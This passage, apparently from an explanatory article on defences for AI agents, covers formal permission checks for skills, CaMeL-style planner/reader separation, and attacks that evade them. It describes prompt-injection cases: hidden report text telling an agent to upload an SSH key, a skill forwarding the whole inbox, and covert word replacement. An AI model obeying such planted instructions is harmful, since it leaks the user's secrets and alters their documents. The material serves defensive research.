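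The model of skills is also incomplete. It infers permissions from recognisable signs such as commands, web addresses and certain keywords, so the proof may not cover an instruction that is worded differently. The proof also does not cover anything the skill downloads after the check. The guarantee for skills while they run is only a design for future work, and it requires a sandbox that works perfectly.

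In tests on 540 computer-generated skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. According to the paper, real harmless skills would be a harder test because they often run programs and use the network. The tool's check for sensitive data flowing to the network found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

Metere's proof covers the running agent as well as the skill's code, and it assumes that the model may do anything an attacker wants. It combines three checks:

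1. A program analyses every script and works out all the effects it could have.
2. The harness rejects any tool request that needs a permission outside the manifest.
3. Another program searches every possible sequence of actions, up to a set length, for one that would change something without an approved entry in the log.

If all three succeed, and the harness keeps checking its log while the agent runs, the skill can't use an undeclared permission. In Metere's worked example, the first check found that a skill for summarising web pages was writing to a folder for which it had declared only read permission. The same check would find the key upload if it were in one of the formatting skill's scripts, but if it were an English instruction, the second check would reject the model's request.

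The proof assumes that the harness has no bugs, that every tool request goes through it, and that the script analysis never misses an effect. Metere's published software doesn't fully meet the last condition because its default analyser looks for text patterns in scripts, though a more rigorous analyser can replace it. The proof also doesn't cover secrets the model reveals in an ordinary message, people being tricked into approving an action, or leaks through indirect signals such as timing.

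Metere also calculates how much information a manipulated model could leak in each tool request. For a skill with *n* declared permissions, the limit is log₂(*n* + 1) bits, or about 1.6 bits with two permissions. But this counts only the model's choice of which permission to use. An attacker could still steal more data, because the contents of a permitted upload could include the whole key.

### Keeping fetched text from becoming instructions

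The barriers so far limit what an agent can do after it has accepted a malicious instruction. CaMeL, a design from 2025, tries to keep text from outside sources from becoming an instruction in the first place. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. It doesn't see any outside text.
2. A separate model with no tools reads web pages, emails and documents, and returns pieces of information that the program asked for.
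3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels every piece of information with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels before each tool call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to format a report and email it to a colleague, and the report contains hidden instructions to upload the SSH key. The reading model might return a false heading, but it can't add an upload to the program. If it returns a different email address, the label shows that the address came from the report, and the software can block anything sent there.

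*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical model of such systems and proves that changing information labelled untrusted can't change anything the system treats as trusted. The result applies only if the labels are correct.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested the basic split between planner and reader, without CaMeL's full set of labels. Attackers' web pages presented stealing a secret as harmless. An ordinary agent leaked the secret in 21% of tests. Marking the page as a separate kind of input didn't help (39%), and neither did SecAlign, an earlier defence against prompt injection (33%). With the split, the rate fell to zero because the model that read the page had no access to the secret.

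More recent work extends the design. *CaMeLoT* adds formal rules that software can check before the plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents, where one agent might pass malicious text to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also predicts that the design will interfere less with useful work as models get better at planning, because the planner must choose the steps before seeing the material.

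Like other defences that separate instructions from data, this one doesn't fit skills easily. A planner has to read a skill to use its instructions for formatting a document, but if the skill is malicious, the planner can then make the upload a step in its program.

A compromise is to let the planner read only skill text that someone has reviewed and pinned, and to treat everything the agent fetches later only as information. The page behind AIR's brand-landingpage skill could then have supplied facts about the software, but no commands to run. Legitimate skills that rely on live instructions would also stop working. For a service like Moltbook, someone would have to review each new version of the instructions before the planner could read it.

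The labels still help if a malicious skill gets through the review. The software can label the SSH key as readable only by the user and refuse to send it, even if the upload is in the plan. The user or the harness has to set that rule. A skill may choose among the actions they permit, as with Gao and colleagues' tickets, but it should never be able to expand the set of permitted actions.

### Harm within the permitted actions

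Pan and colleagues found two kinds of attack that their manifests couldn't stop. In one, an email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to another address "for monitoring". Forwarding them used the same permissions as sending an ordinary email. Limits on recipients could stop this attack, but would inconvenience people who often write to new contacts.

The other attack used a document skill to replace politically sensitive words in the user's text. It needed no network access, secret files or unusual commands, so a sandbox would not have stopped it. A plan or ticket that allowed the agent to edit the document would probably have allowed these edits too. Attackers can also divide the harm between several skills, each of which stays within its own permissions.

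Proofs can even make this kind of harm harder to notice. Once a skill has passed Metere's checks, the harness no longer requires the user's approval for permitted actions that can't be undone. This means far fewer interruptions, but the user also loses a chance to question an action such as forwarding the whole inbox.

For documents, the harness can keep the original and show the user what changed. A formatting job shouldn't change any words, so if it did, the user could see the replacements and restore the original words. The user can't take back a forwarded email, so the harness should ask before taking that kind of action, even when the manifest allows it.
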